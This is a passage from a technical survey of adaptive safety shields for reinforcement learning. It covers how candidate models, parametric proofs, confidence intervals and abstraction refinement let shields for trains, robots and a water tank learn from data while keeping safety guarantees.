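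They give an example in which ruling out some model at every opportunity isn't enough. An agent can set a quantity $x$ to 0 or 1, but only once. After that, $x$ changes at a constant rate of 0, at a constant rate of 5, or at a rate equal to $x$. Suppose the true rate is 0. If the agent sets $x$ to 0, it rules out the rate of 5, but it can never tell the other two candidates apart because $x$ stays at 0 under both. Setting $x$ to 1 would have distinguished all three.

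The assumption can also fail in driving. Nothing the car does will reveal how hard the driver in front would brake in an emergency, so candidate models that differ only in this may remain in the set for the whole drive.

A finite list of candidates is also poorly suited to a continuous unknown. If the brakes slow the car by exactly 4 m/s every second in one candidate and exactly 5 in the other, but the true value is 4.7, both candidates are wrong. Each candidate would have to cover a range of values, and the designer would have to choose ranges that leave no gaps.

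### Changing a model together with its proof

Each candidate model needs its own safety proof, and writing many proofs by hand would take a lot of work, so Fulton and Platzer automate common changes to a model. A verification-preserving model update takes a model and its safety proof script, and returns a changed model with a new proof script. The designer usually makes these updates before the system runs, because computing them during operation would take too long.

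One update replaces a symbol, such as the braking strength, with a measured value. Another adds a disturbance to the equations of motion and makes the controller leave a larger margin. A third turns a stationary obstacle into one that moves in a circle, and the new controller avoids the whole circle. In each case, the program first changes the assumption about the world, then derives the controller and the proof from it.

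One can even start without a model. One update takes data from earlier runs and a safety requirement, fits linear equations to the data, and produces a controller and a proof that it is safe for the fitted equations. The data determine whether these equations describe the real system.

Fulton and Platzer tested µlearning on a simulated cruise control that had to keep its distance from the car in front. An unknown factor multiplied the acceleration the controller requested. The factor was constant within an episode but could change between episodes. They created the candidates by adding the factor to the model and then filling in possible values.

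In 1,000 training episodes of up to 100 steps, µlearning had no crashes and collected more reward than justified speculative control, which crashed 204 times. This earlier method relies on a single model and lets the agent experiment when that model turns out to be wrong. Much of µlearning's advantage comes from better prior knowledge, since its candidate models included the unknown factor and the earlier method's model did not. The researchers translated the monitors into Python by hand, so the proofs don't strictly cover the code they ran.

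Deleting a candidate is permanent, which is a problem if conditions change. In another experiment, a car first had to cross an intersection with other traffic and then avoid a pedestrian at a crossing. Fulton and Platzer restored the full set of candidates when the car moved from one task to the next. This is safe if every possible end state of one task is a safe starting state for the next.

### Proofs with adjustable bounds

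*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the list of candidates with a single proof that covers a continuous range of them. The proof contains symbols for the bounds on the unknown quantities, and the shield fills in better values as measurements arrive.

In their main example, a train must stop before position $e$. The driver requests an acceleration $u$, but the train's actual acceleration is $\theta u+\varphi$, where $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are unknown. The shield knows only a lower bound $\underline\theta$ and an upper bound $\bar\varphi$. If the strongest braking the driver can request is $B$, the train is sure to slow down by at least $\underline\theta B-\bar\varphi$. For a train at position $x$ with speed $v$, the braking rule becomes

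$$x+\frac{v^2}{2(\underline\theta B-\bar\varphi)}\leq e.$$

Suppose $B$ is 5 m/s² and the train's speed is 20 m/s. With initial bounds of $\underline\theta=0.8$ and $\bar\varphi=0.5$, the guaranteed braking is 3.5 m/s² and the train needs 57 m to stop. If measurements improve the bounds to 0.95 and 0.1, the guaranteed braking rises to 4.65 m/s² and 43 m is enough.

Feng and colleagues require that better bounds can only enlarge the set of safe states. Otherwise, new information could turn a state the shield had allowed into one with no safe way out.

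### Learning from noisy measurements

µlearning deletes a model after a single contradiction, which is risky if the sensors are noisy. Feng and colleagues instead calculate bounds that may be wrong with a small probability $\varepsilon$. In a second version of the train example, the unknown is the effect $f(x)$ of the track's slope on the train's acceleration. It can change by at most $k$ per metre. If the train has measured $\omega_i$ at position $x_i$, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, then with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$

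$$f(x)\leq\sum_i\lambda_i\big(\omega_i+k|x-x_i|\big)+\sigma z_\varepsilon\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

The weights $\lambda_i$ add up to 1, and normal noise exceeds its mean by more than $z_\varepsilon$ standard deviations with probability $\varepsilon$.

In this formula, averaging more measurements reduces the noise but requires older ones from further away. For example, let $\sigma=0.1$ m/s², $k=0.01$ m/s² per metre and $\varepsilon=10^{-7}$, with one measurement per metre. Using only the latest measurement adds a margin of 0.52 m/s². Averaging the last 25 reduces it to 0.22, but averaging the last 100 raises it to 0.55. The agent can learn how many measurements to combine.

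This freedom could undermine the guarantee if the agent picked favourable measurements. Suppose it calculated 100 independent bounds, each with a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and kept only the tightest. The chance that at least one is wrong is almost 10%, and a wrong bound is likely to be the tightest. The agent therefore has to choose the weights without seeing the measured values, and it can't reuse a measurement in a later control step.

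Each new bound uses up part of a safety budget, the total probability of error that the designer accepts. When the budget runs out, the shield stops improving its bounds but keeps using the ones it has. Feng and colleagues prove that, with a budget of $\varepsilon$, the system stays safe forever with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, so the guarantee doesn't weaken as a run gets longer.

They compared an adaptive shield, a fixed shield that never updates its bounds, and no shield. The table gives averages over three training runs:

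| Task | Reward without shield | Reward with adaptive shield | Reward with fixed shield | Training crashes without shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
| Train on irregular tracks, low noise | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
| Train on smoother tracks, high noise | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

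Neither shield allowed a crash during training or testing. The adaptive shield recovered much of the reward that the fixed one lost. In the bridge task, the fixed shield made learning impossible, because the robot couldn't cross the river without finding out where the bridge was. With the adaptive shield, the robot learned to walk up to the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it saw the bridge.

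The experiments are too short to confirm the guarantee directly. In four of the five settings, the budget was $10^{-7}$ per episode, or 0.04% over 4,000 episodes. Zero crashes would be likely even if the true failure rate were many times higher. The case for safety therefore depends on the proof and its assumptions, such as a correct value for $k$ and independent noise with a known distribution.

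Running the shield added less than 15% to the training time. The main burden is the work it requires from an expert. The four case studies produced 32 statements to prove, of which 27 needed little or no human help. An experienced user could prove each of the other five in under an hour.

### Related methods in control engineering

Control engineers use the same principle in safety filters that calculate where a trusted backup controller would take the system. In *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions*, Daş and van Wijk (2026) estimate the unknown parameters while the system runs and compute a certified bound on the error of each estimate. The filter then leaves a margin for the effect of these errors on the predicted path. Daş and van Wijk prove that the system stays safe even when its motors or brakes have limited strength.

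In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) learned a single description of the unsafe states for many values of road friction and disturbance. They used it on a full-scale vehicle driving near its handling limit. Lap times differed by 3.1% across the three versions they tested, so using one description for many conditions did not slow the vehicle much. However, the description takes friction as an input, so the vehicle still needs a reliable estimate of it.

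Parameters that change during a run are harder to handle, because old bounds may no longer hold. Feng and colleagues account for gradual changes along the track by loosening an old bound as the train moves. *LBA-CBF* (2026) considers a robot whose parameters can change without warning, and evaluates the safety condition under several candidate models using recent observations.

### Estimating hidden parameters with a neural network

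All the shields with formal guarantees so far need equations that say how the parameters affect the system. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, learn this relationship from data. Before the agent starts, they train a set of neural networks $g_1,\ldots,g_k$. The predicted next state is a weighted sum,

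$$\hat s'=\sum_{i=1}^k b_i\,g_i(s,a).$$

During operation, least squares finds the weights $b_i$ that best fit the recent transitions. These weights serve as the unknown parameters, and updating them requires no retraining.

When the robot is close to an obstacle, the shield predicts the outcomes of several possible actions. It subtracts a margin for prediction errors from each predicted distance to danger, and picks one of the actions with the most distance left. It sets the margin using conformal prediction, which is based on the sizes of past errors. In the basic version, with 99 past errors and a permitted failure rate of 2%, the margin is the 98th smallest error. The shield uses a variant that adjusts the margin over time. If no action passes the test, the shield takes the one with the best score.

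The guarantee is much weaker than that of Feng and colleagues. If prediction errors stay within the margin with probability at least $1-\delta$, the long-run share of steps with a violation is at most

$$\delta+\bar\epsilon(1-\delta),$$

where $\bar\epsilon$ is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how often the shield fails to select a safe action. The theorem doesn't say how large $\bar\epsilon$ is. Even if it is zero, a $\delta$ of 2% permits an average of 20 violations in 1,000 steps. The shield also typically looks only one or two steps ahead, so it may brake too late.

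Kwon and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots with four tasks each. During training, gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction varied between 0.3 and 1.7. In the harder tests, these values were between 0.15 and 0.3 or between 1.7 and 2.5, and there were more obstacles. The researchers combined the shield with a training method that steers the agent away from risky actions. In these tests, the combination had few violations and high rewards. Some established methods also had few violations but earned lower rewards, even though they had the true parameter values. The robots were close enough to danger to trigger the full check in 7% to 29% of steps, and episodes took 5% to 45% longer to run.

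The approach needs data that resemble the conditions the robot will meet. Kwon and colleagues trained the networks on 1,000 simulated episodes, and they warn that the shield may fail if the training data cover extreme conditions poorly. They haven't yet tested it on a physical robot.

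## Tightening the numbers in the seed with data

The adaptive shields in the previous section updated a few shared parameters while the system ran. Data can also narrow the separate probability ranges in an interval MDP. The transition graph stays fixed here because the designer already knows which outcomes each action can have. Observations change only the model's probabilities for those outcomes.

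The robot in the earlier example has to complete five steps safely with probability 0.85. Experts put the failure rate of advancing over the wet ramp at 0.02 to 0.10, and the robust shield will allow "advance" at the first step once the upper bound falls to just under 0.04. If the true failure rate is 0.02, how much data does it take to lower the bound that far?

### Intersecting the expert's range with a confidence interval

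The designer can compute a confidence interval from the data and keep only the part within the expert's range. If the expert is right, the remaining interval contains the true probability whenever the confidence interval does, so the confidence level stays the same.

Suppose an action has failed $k$ times in $N$ trials, and the designer accepts a probability of at most $\tau$ that the interval misses the true value. The simplest interval comes from Hoeffding's inequality:

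$$\frac kN\pm\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\tau)}{2N}}.$$

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use Clopper–Pearson intervals instead, whose bounds are quantiles of the beta distribution:

$$\text{lower}=\mathrm{Beta}^{-1}\!\left(\tfrac\tau2;\,k,\,N-k+1\right),\qquad \text{upper}=\mathrm{Beta}^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac\tau2;\,k+1,\,N-k\right).$$

The lower bound is 0 if $k=0$. The upper bound is 1 if $k=N$, and otherwise it is the failure probability at which $k$ or fewer failures would occur with probability $\tau/2$.

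With 2 failures in 100 trials and $\tau=0.05$, the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.002 to 0.070. Intersecting it with the expert's range gives 0.02 to 0.070. Hoeffding's upper bound is 0.156, so using it does not narrow the expert's range.

### How many trials it takes

The table shows the upper bounds when exactly 2% of the trials fail, again with $\tau=0.05$:

| Trials | Failures | Hoeffding | Clopper–Pearson |
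|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.156 | 0.070 |
| 400 | 8 | 0.088 | 0.039 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.063 | 0.031 |
| 4,600 | 92 | 0.040 | 0.024 |

Lowering the bound from 0.10 to 0.04 takes about 400 trials with Clopper–Pearson and about 4,600 with Hoeffding. Hoeffding's interval has the same width for every failure rate, so it must be wide enough for a fair coin, whose variance is about 13 times that of an event with probability 0.02.

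Getting an upper bound below 0.04 also depends partly on chance. With 400 trials, the robot can see at most 8 failures, and if the true failure rate is 2%, the chance of that is only about 59%. With 800 trials, it can see up to 21, and the chance rises to about 91%.

The shield's guarantee requires the intervals for all of the model's transitions to be correct at once. Designers usually divide the permitted error evenly among the transitions, as *What Are the Odds?* (2024) describes. The probability that at least one interval is wrong is then at most the total permitted error. With 1,000 transitions and a total error of 5%, $\tau$ falls to 0.00005, and the robot would need about 1,400 trials of each action in each state with Clopper–Pearson, or 13,200 with Hoeffding. This is another reason to keep the seed small.

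### Checking the data more than once

A confidence interval is valid for a number of trials fixed in advance. A designer who recomputes the shield as data arrive gets many intervals, and each is another chance for an error. The upper bound of a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval has at most a 2.5% chance of falling below an action's true failure rate. Over ten updates, the chance of at least one such error can be as high as 25%. If the designer stops collecting data as soon as the bound looks good enough, a bound that is too low stays in the model.

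Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) surveyed algorithms that estimate an unknown MDP in rounds and found this mistake in most of them (*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*). One remedy is to allot half of the permitted error to the first update, a quarter to the second, and so on. By the tenth update, $\tau$ is about a thousandth of its original value, and Hoeffding's method needs 2.9 times as many trials for the same width.

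Kueffner and colleagues instead use confidence sequences, which are series of intervals that, with a chosen probability, all contain the true value. On average, their tool needed a fiftieth of the samples that the previous best method required. But it was free to visit unsafe states, so this figure doesn't show how quickly an agent could learn under a shield.

With confidence sequences, the designer also never has to loosen a bound, because if all the intervals contain the true value, so does their intersection. Each update can then add to the actions that a robust shield with a fixed threshold allows, but never remove any.

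### Giving the expert's range a strength

Once a confidence interval lies inside the expert's range, the range has no further effect. In the example, Clopper–Pearson would need the same 400 trials if no expert had been asked. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, use a method in which the expert's opinion keeps its influence. Their linearly updating intervals (LUI) treat the range as if it came from earlier observations. The number of these imaginary observations is the strength $n$ of the range. After $N$ real trials with $k$ failures, the new bounds are

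$$\underline P'=\frac{n\underline P+k}{n+N},\qquad \overline P'=\frac{n\overline P+k}{n+N}.$$

The expert gives two strengths, a minimum and a maximum. The update uses the maximum for the lower bounds if no outcome occurred less often than its lower bound allows, and for the upper bounds if none occurred more often than its upper bound allows. Otherwise, the data conflict with the range, and the update uses the minimum so that the data count for more. Both strengths then increase by $N$.

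Suppose the expert gives the range 0.02 to 0.10 for a failure, and correspondingly 0.90 to 0.98 for success, with strengths of 50 and 100. If the robot then fails 4 times in 200 trials, the data agree with the range. The new bounds are

$$\frac{100\times0.02+4}{300}=0.02\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{100\times0.10+4}{300}=0.047.$$

This is as if 100 earlier trials had produced between 2 and 10 failures. If the robot had failed 40 times instead, the minimum strength would apply, and the new range would be 0.164 to 0.18, entirely outside the old one.

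When 2% of trials fail, the upper bound falls from 0.10 to 0.04 once there are three times as many real observations as imaginary ones. This takes about 300 trials at a strength of 100, but only about 30 at a strength of 10. With no expert knowledge, starting from a range of 0 to 1 with a strength of 10, it would take about 480 trials to reach the same bound. A good expert range can therefore greatly reduce the amount of data needed, but the reduction depends on the strength the expert chooses.

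### Why these intervals carry no guarantee

A bound that falls this quickly can easily be wrong. At a strength of 10, one failure in 50 trials lowers the upper bound to 0.033. But an action that really fails 5% of the time has a 28% chance of failing at most once in 50 trials.

More data make the intervals more accurate but less likely to contain the true value. As long as the data agree with the range, the width of an LUI interval shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/N$, while the random error in the observed frequency shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.05 and the expert gives the same range and strengths as before. The new interval contains 0.05 with probability 90% after a single batch of 100 trials, but only about 16% after a single batch of 10,000. With 10,000 trials, the errors are typically around 0.2 percentage points, so they matter mainly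 for actions close to the shield's threshold.

Schnitzer and colleagues also note that LUI doesn't guarantee that the learned intervals contain the true model. In their experiments they set the strength to 0, which makes both bounds equal to the observed frequency.

LUI converges to the true probabilities if these stay constant, and it can recover from a bad start. Suilen and colleagues compared it on six small tasks with Hoeffding intervals, point estimates and UCRL2, a reinforcement learning algorithm that also keeps sets of possible probabilities. LUI was the first to find an optimal policy on every task. Policies based on point estimates often performed worse than the estimated model predicted, while predictions from intervals were usually cautious. The agents collected data by acting as if the most favourable model within the intervals were correct. This explores efficiently but only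 suits tasks where violations during data collection are acceptable, such as tasks in a simulator.

Suilen and colleagues cap the strength so that the method can also follow a changing environment. If an interval rests on 10,000 observations, 100 new ones move it only about 1% of the way towards the new frequency. With a cap of 100, they move it halfway. In a test where two actions swapped their probabilities partway through, only LUI found the optimal policy both before and after the change, and it recovered faster with lower caps. But with a cap, the width can shrink by a constant factor at every update, so the width soon stops reflecting how uncertain the estimate is.

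### How a cautious shield can block its own data

All these calculations assume that the robot tries the action, which a robust shield may prevent. If the shield always looks five steps ahead, it blocks "advance" every time, just as it would block an action that had already proved dangerous. The robot therefore collects no data on "advance", and the upper bound stays at 0.10.

Data on other actions can sometimes resolve this. If the detour really fails 1% of the time, about 3,100 detours with 31 failures lower the upper bound on its failure probability from 0.03 to 0.0142. The worst-case probability of advancing once and then taking four detours without failure is now $0.90\times0.9858^4=0.85$, so the shield allows "advance" even though the robot has never tried it. This works only because the experts' bound for "advance" was already fairly low.

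Otherwise the agent has to explore outside the shield. If the robot picks one of its two actions at random in 5% of its steps, it tries "advance" in 2.5% of steps and needs about 16,000 steps to collect 400 trials. About 8 of these trials will fail if the true failure rate is 2%, and about 40 if it is 10%.

### Learning the model and the policy together

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues combine these ideas in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The agent knows the transition graph but not the probabilities, and it has no simulator that it can set to any state it likes. Violations during training therefore count. The algorithm works as follows:

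1. Start with no observations and an untrained policy.
2. Before the first episode, and then every $u$ episodes, estimate the model from all transitions observed so far and compute a new shield from it.
3. At each step, pick a random action with probability $\varepsilon$, ignoring the shield. Otherwise take the action that the policy rates highest among those the shield allows.
4. Record the resulting transition and use it, together with the reward, to update the policy.

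By default, the researchers update every 1,000 episodes, set $\varepsilon$ to 0.05, and use a robust shield based on LUI with strengths of 5 and 10. The shield looks $h=100$ steps ahead and normally allows the actions whose worst-case safety $\sigma_h(s,a)$ is at least 0.95, which means a risk of at most 5%. If no action qualifies, a fallback rule allows those that are almost as safe as the safest one:

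$$\sigma_h(s,a)\geq\max_{a'}\sigma_h(s,a')-\kappa,\qquad \kappa=0.01.$$

The first shield relied mostly on the fallback rule. Without data, the intervals are so wide that in the worst case almost any action with an uncertain outcome ends in a violation, and no action reaches a worst-case safety of 0.95. The shield is still less strict than that threshold implies, because if every action in a state has a worst-case safety close to zero, all of them are within 0.01 of the best and the fallback allows them all.

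The first update usually changed the shield a great deal. In three of the five environments, the agent's reward dropped at that point and then recovered. Different actions were now available, so the agent was in effect facing a new environment. The drop shows why it matters in practice that, as noted earlier, the usual convergence proofs assume a fixed shield. In most environments, one or two updates were enough for the normal rule to apply most of the time.

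### Five environments

The researchers ran each configuration 100 times. For comparison, they trained agents without a shield and agents with an "oracle" shield that used the true probabilities. In the aircraft task, the agent must keep its distance from another aircraft that changes altitude at random. In "antlion", an ant walks around a predator and may slip towards it. "Sinkholes" has several goals and many holes. "Crossroads" offers a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, each 100 steps long. In "gravity", the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well that can drag it in.

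The table shows the average reward of the final policies and the share of their episodes that contain a violation:

| Environment | States | Reward without shield | Violations without shield | Reward with adaptive shield | Violations with adaptive shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1,665 | 14.36 | 7.3% | 14.89 | 8.3% |
| Antlion | 400 | 6.62 | 9.0% | 5.27 | 4.5% |
| Sinkholes | 400 | 65.62 | 3.7% | 57.05 | 3.6% |
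| Crossroads | 202 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| Gravity | 2,000 | 30.35 | 99.2% | 8.27 | 3.9% |

The adaptive shield made the largest difference in crossroads and gravity, where agents without a shield accepted violations for higher rewards despite the strong penalty the researchers had added. In sinkholes, it lowered the reward and barely improved safety.

Comparing the adaptive shield with the oracle shield shows how much of the lost reward is due to missing knowledge. In gravity, the agent with the oracle shield earned a reward of 19.86 and had violations in 4.5% of episodes. The agent with the adaptive shield was about as safe but earned less than half the reward. In most environments, agents had about as many violations during training with the adaptive shield as with the oracle.

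The horizon also mattered. In crossroads, shields that looked ahead 75 steps or fewer let the agent take the risky road, and 40.1% of episodes ended in a violation. In gravity, a horizon of 6 steps gave a reward of 24.61 with violations in 47.1% of episodes, while a horizon of 200 steps gave a reward of 1.24 with violations in 1.5%.

### Why the shielded aircraft was slightly less safe

In the aircraft task, the final policies had more violations with the robust shield than without one. The researchers attribute this to uneven data. The agent finds an imperfect route early and uses it often, so the intervals along that route become narrow. Other routes may be safer, but their intervals stay wide, so their worst cases look bad.

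The fallback rule can then keep the agent on the first route. Suppose, for example, that the agent has tried route A 1,000 times with 80 failures and route B 25 times with 1 failure. Starting from a range of 0 to 1 and a maximum strength of 10, LUI gives a worst-case safety of $920/1010=0.91$ for A and $24/35=0.69$ for B. Neither reaches 0.95, so the fallback applies and allows only A. The few trials of B suggest that it fails only 4% of the time, compared with 8% for A, but the agent cannot switch to B as it could without a shield.

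This task was especially prone to the problem because learning how the other aircraft moves takes more data than learning about fixed obstacles. Late in training, the shield was still using the fallback in most cases. More frequent updates made the result worse. Updating every 250 episodes led to violations in 12.9% of episodes, compared with 7.0% when updating every 2,000, probably because an early update fixes a route based on less data. In gravity, updating every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000 reduced violations from 8.2% to 0%, but it also lowered the reward from 12.92 to −2.32.

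An optimistic shield avoids this problem by treating an unexplored route as safe until there is evidence that it isn't. But the agent has to risk taking the route to find out whether it is safe. The researchers suggest starting with an optimistic shield and gradually raising the safety threshold, but they haven't tested this.

### The cost of exploring outside the shield

A random action in step 3 can be any action, including one that leads directly to a violation. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, a 100-step episode contains at least one random choice with probability 99.4%. The shield's calculation also assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible after each allowed action, and random choices break this assumption. The 5% limit therefore doesn't bound the risk during training.

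Another version explores only among the actions the shield allows. In some environments this made no significant difference, because the first route the agent found was good enough. In antlion and gravity, the restricted agents missed better routes because they stopped trying new actions once the shield allowed one way through. Even with unrestricted exploration, the agents in antlion mostly kept to narrow paths, whereas those with the oracle shield moved more freely.

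The average error of the learned model fell most at the first update and changed little afterwards, because the agents rarely visited large parts of the environment. Learning accurate probabilities for those parts would have required dangerous visits and would hardly have changed the final policy.

### Estimators, priors and two printed formulas

The experiments compared LUI with Hoeffding intervals and with point estimates that add imaginary observations. Only the Hoeffding intervals had a statistical guarantee, but they needed more data, and robust shields based on them sometimes never became precise enough to use the normal rule. The formula for these intervals divides the permitted error among the transitions but not among the updates, so the guarantee covers only one update.

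In antlion, agents with a shield based on point estimates almost never left the area around the start. The imaginary observations may partly explain this. The researchers gave each possible outcome a weight of 10, so an untried action with two outcomes has an estimated failure probability of 50%. After 100 trials with 2 failures, the estimate is still $11/118$, or about 9%.

Two formulas in this literature need correcting before use. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding* gives the half-width of a Hoeffding interval as $\ln(2/\tau)/(2N)$, without the square root. By this formula, the robot would need only 93 trials to get a half-width of 0.02, instead of more than 4,600. For an event with probability 0.5, an interval that narrow from 93 trials would contain the true value only about a third of the time. The omission is probably a misprint, since the earlier papers the method builds on include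 the root. The results also suggest a misprint, because without the root the intervals would shrink in proportion to $1/N$, much like LUI's, and wouldn't need so much more data than LUI's. Suilen and colleagues include the root but divide the width of the interval by the number of transitions. They should divide the permitted error instead, because otherwise a larger model gets narrower intervals from the same amount of data per action.

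The researchers didn't test how the choice of prior affects an adaptive shield; they kept its strengths at 5 and 10 throughout and left other values for future work. The starting ranges must have been wide, since at first the robust shield classified every action as unsafe and the optimistic one classified almost every action as safe. The experiments therefore don't show how much a good expert range would help. Suilen and colleagues varied the strength on one grid task and found little difference, but their agents explored without a shield. Under a shield, the prior also determines which actions the agent can try, so it could matter much more.

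### Building the shield from a fixed dataset

Sometimes the agent can't collect any data. A hospital or a factory may have years of records from an existing controller but no permission to experiment. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) presents a method for computing a shield from such a dataset. The designer supplies the transition graph, the unsafe states and a set of target states.

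The method builds Hoeffding intervals for all transitions, with a total error probability of at most 10% in the experiments. For each action, it then computes the worst-case probability of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state, and allows the action if this probability exceeds a chosen threshold. If no action passes in a state, it uses the same fallback rule as the adaptive method. Galesloot and colleagues prove that, if every state has at least one action that passes, then with probability at least 90% every allowed action also meets the threshold in the real system. The method computes the intervals only once, so repeated checking doesn't weaken this guarantee. The guarantee covers single decisions, not a policy's total risk.

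The shield then restricts SPIBB, an existing method for improving the old controller. SPIBB changes the controller's behaviour only where the dataset has enough examples, and otherwise copies it. Copying is safe only if the old controller was safe, so the shielded version first removes the blocked actions from the old controller and divides their probability equally among the allowed ones.

The researchers tested this on four benchmarks, running each experiment 1,000 times, and reported the average result for all runs and for the worst 10. The shield helped most with small datasets, where methods without it often chose unsafe actions for lack of evidence. In a Pac-Man maze with about 118,000 states, the worst 10 runs with the shield did better on average than the full set of runs without it, at every dataset size. In Frozen Lake, a grid with holes in the ice, shielded policies learned from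 small datasets avoided the holes but never reached the goal.

With large datasets, shielded and unshielded methods performed about equally well. In some benchmarks, the old controller with the blocked actions removed got worse as the dataset grew. Narrower intervals raised the worst-case safety of many actions above the threshold, so the shield allowed more of the old controller's poor choices. Galesloot and colleagues had chosen thresholds that worked well for small datasets and found it hard to choose one that suits every size.

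## Refining the structure of the seed with data

A shield can block a safe action because its model merges too many states. The water-tank shield with 10-litre cells, for example, blocks opening the valve at level 75, although the real level can rise only to 81 before the agent may close the valve again. Better probabilities don't unblock the action, so the designer has to change the model's states or transitions.

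### Testing whether a danger is real

Counterexample-guided refinement finds the merged states worth splitting. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, developed it for checking programs, where a counterexample is a path to an error. Henzinger, Jhala and Majumdar (2003), in *Counterexample-guided Control*, extended it to games. A single path isn't enough there, because the agent could leave it by choosing another action. The counterexample is therefore a strategy for the environment, which has an answer to everything the agent might do. In a safety game with finitely many states, this strategy forms a tree whose branches all end in an error or in a state where the agent has no action left. Dahrendorf's *Summary* (2008) sets out the algorithm:

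1. Solve the safety game on the coarse model. If the agent can win from the start, stop.
2. Otherwise, write down the environment's winning strategy as a tree.
3. Work from the ends of the tree back to its root, and mark the real states in which the danger exists. Where the environment moves next, mark a real state if at least one of its moves leads to a marked state. Where the agent moves next, mark it only if the environment's strategy defeats every action available there.
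4. If the root contains a marked state, the danger is real and the agent can't win. Otherwise, split the merged states so that marked and unmarked states are separate, recompute the transitions and return to step 1.

When it is the agent's turn to move, the algorithm also groups the unmarked states by the action that lets the agent escape. The algorithm always terminates if the real game has finitely many states, but it may keep splitting forever if there are infinitely many.

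The algorithm stops as soon as the agent has a winning strategy. It would leave the tank's 10-litre cells as they are, because a shield already exists for them. A designer who wants a more permissive shield can apply the same test to each blocked action.

### Splitting the tank's top cell

In the coarse model, opening the valve at level 75 can take the tank through the cells 81–90 and 91–99 to an overflow within three seconds. The test works backward from the overflow and marks the real states from which the tank can follow the rest of this path. The level rises by at most 2 litres per second, so in the top cell the test marks only levels 98 and 99. The tank can't reach either level in one second from the cell 81–90, because the highest level it can reach is 92. No state in that cell is marked, so the path is spurious. The program then splits the top cell into 91–97 and 98–99.

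Repeating the test moves the limit for opening up to its true value:

| Path that blocks opening | Levels from which it is real | Split | New limit for opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71–80, 81–90, 91–99, overflow | None | 91–97 and 98–99 | 80 |
| 81–90, 91–97, 98–99, overflow | None | 91–95 and 96–97 | 90 |
| 91–95, 96–97, 98–99, overflow | 94 and 95 | 91–93 and 94–95 | 93 |

Three similar splits at the bottom of the tank lower the limit for closing from 31 to 4. The model then has 16 cells, and its shield keeps all 384 safe choices. The shield built from 20 equal cells of 5 litres kept only 93% of them.

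The saving comes from adding detail only where it affects the outcome. *Counterexample-guided Planning* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2012) contrasts this with adding a whole variable to the model, which divides every state. The ancestor construction for safety-relevant fragments adds whole variables in this way. The paper also extends the method to games with probabilities and rewards. Its models merge only states in which the agent or its opponent chooses, never those in which the next state is random, so the method doesn't average the risks of different states. In an example with eleven states, the agent can guarantee an average reward of 0.7, but only 0.15 in a model that merges too many states.

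### Why splitting is safe and deleting is not

Splitting a cell preserves safety if the program recomputes all possible moves into and out of the new cells, because every real step then still has a counterpart in the model. In the tank example, the program can do this because the designer has already specified that the level rises by at most 2 litres per second. The refinement makes better use of this limit without adding new facts about the tank.

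Data can help choose which cells to split, for instance those where the shield overrides the agent most often. A bad choice wastes computing time but doesn't make the shield unsafe.

A shield can become unsafe if a transition is deleted from its model because nobody has observed it. Suppose the tank starts half full and runs for a year under the original shield with 10-litre cells. The agent may leave the valve open at levels up to 90, but must close it once the level enters the top cell. The level therefore never exceeds 92, and the records contain no overflow. If a program then deletes the overflow transition, the tank in the new model can't overflow, and the new shield lets the agent leave the valve open until the real tank overflows.

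Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this error by excluding an unseen transition only after enough trials of the action in that state. Here there are no trials with the valve open in the top cell. Even a thousand would be weak evidence if they all started at 91 or 92, because the tank can't overflow from there in one second. The researchers' test for merging states guards against this problem.

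### Adding states when the system reaches them

Counterexample-guided refinement needs a detailed description of the system to test whether a danger is real. Other methods let observations determine the model's states.

*Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (Pranger, Bloem and colleagues, 2020) uses data to refine the structure of a traffic-light model. A state consists of the number of cars waiting on each of four roads and the traffic-light controller's latest command. The queues have no upper limit, so the model has a cut-off for each road and treats longer queues as if they were at the cut-off. The first model has cut-offs of 3 cars and thus $4^4\times2=512$ states. At regular intervals, the program raises each cut-off to the longest queue observed since the last update, re-estimates the probabilities and computes a new shield.

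In one simulation, most of the traffic moved to a single road after 500 seconds. The cut-offs in one run gradually rose to 8, 7, 11 and 4, which gives 8,640 states. The shields reduced waiting times by orders of magnitude compared with a controller that switched every 20 seconds. Shields with a high penalty for overriding the controller rarely intervened until the cut-offs had risen, because the first model treated a queue of 3 cars the same as one of 12.

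These shields balance waiting times against a penalty for intervening, and the experiments didn't measure safety violations. The late updates would be a problem if the shields had to enforce a safety requirement. For example, if no queue may exceed 10 cars, a model with a cut-off of 3 has no state that violates the requirement, so the designer would have to set the initial cut-offs above 10.

The method also starts with considerable prior knowledge, including how each queue can change per step and the usual traffic density. Pranger and colleagues suggest that a generic shield, which initially treats all changes as equally likely, could adapt to many places, but they do not report testing one.

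### Learning an automaton during training

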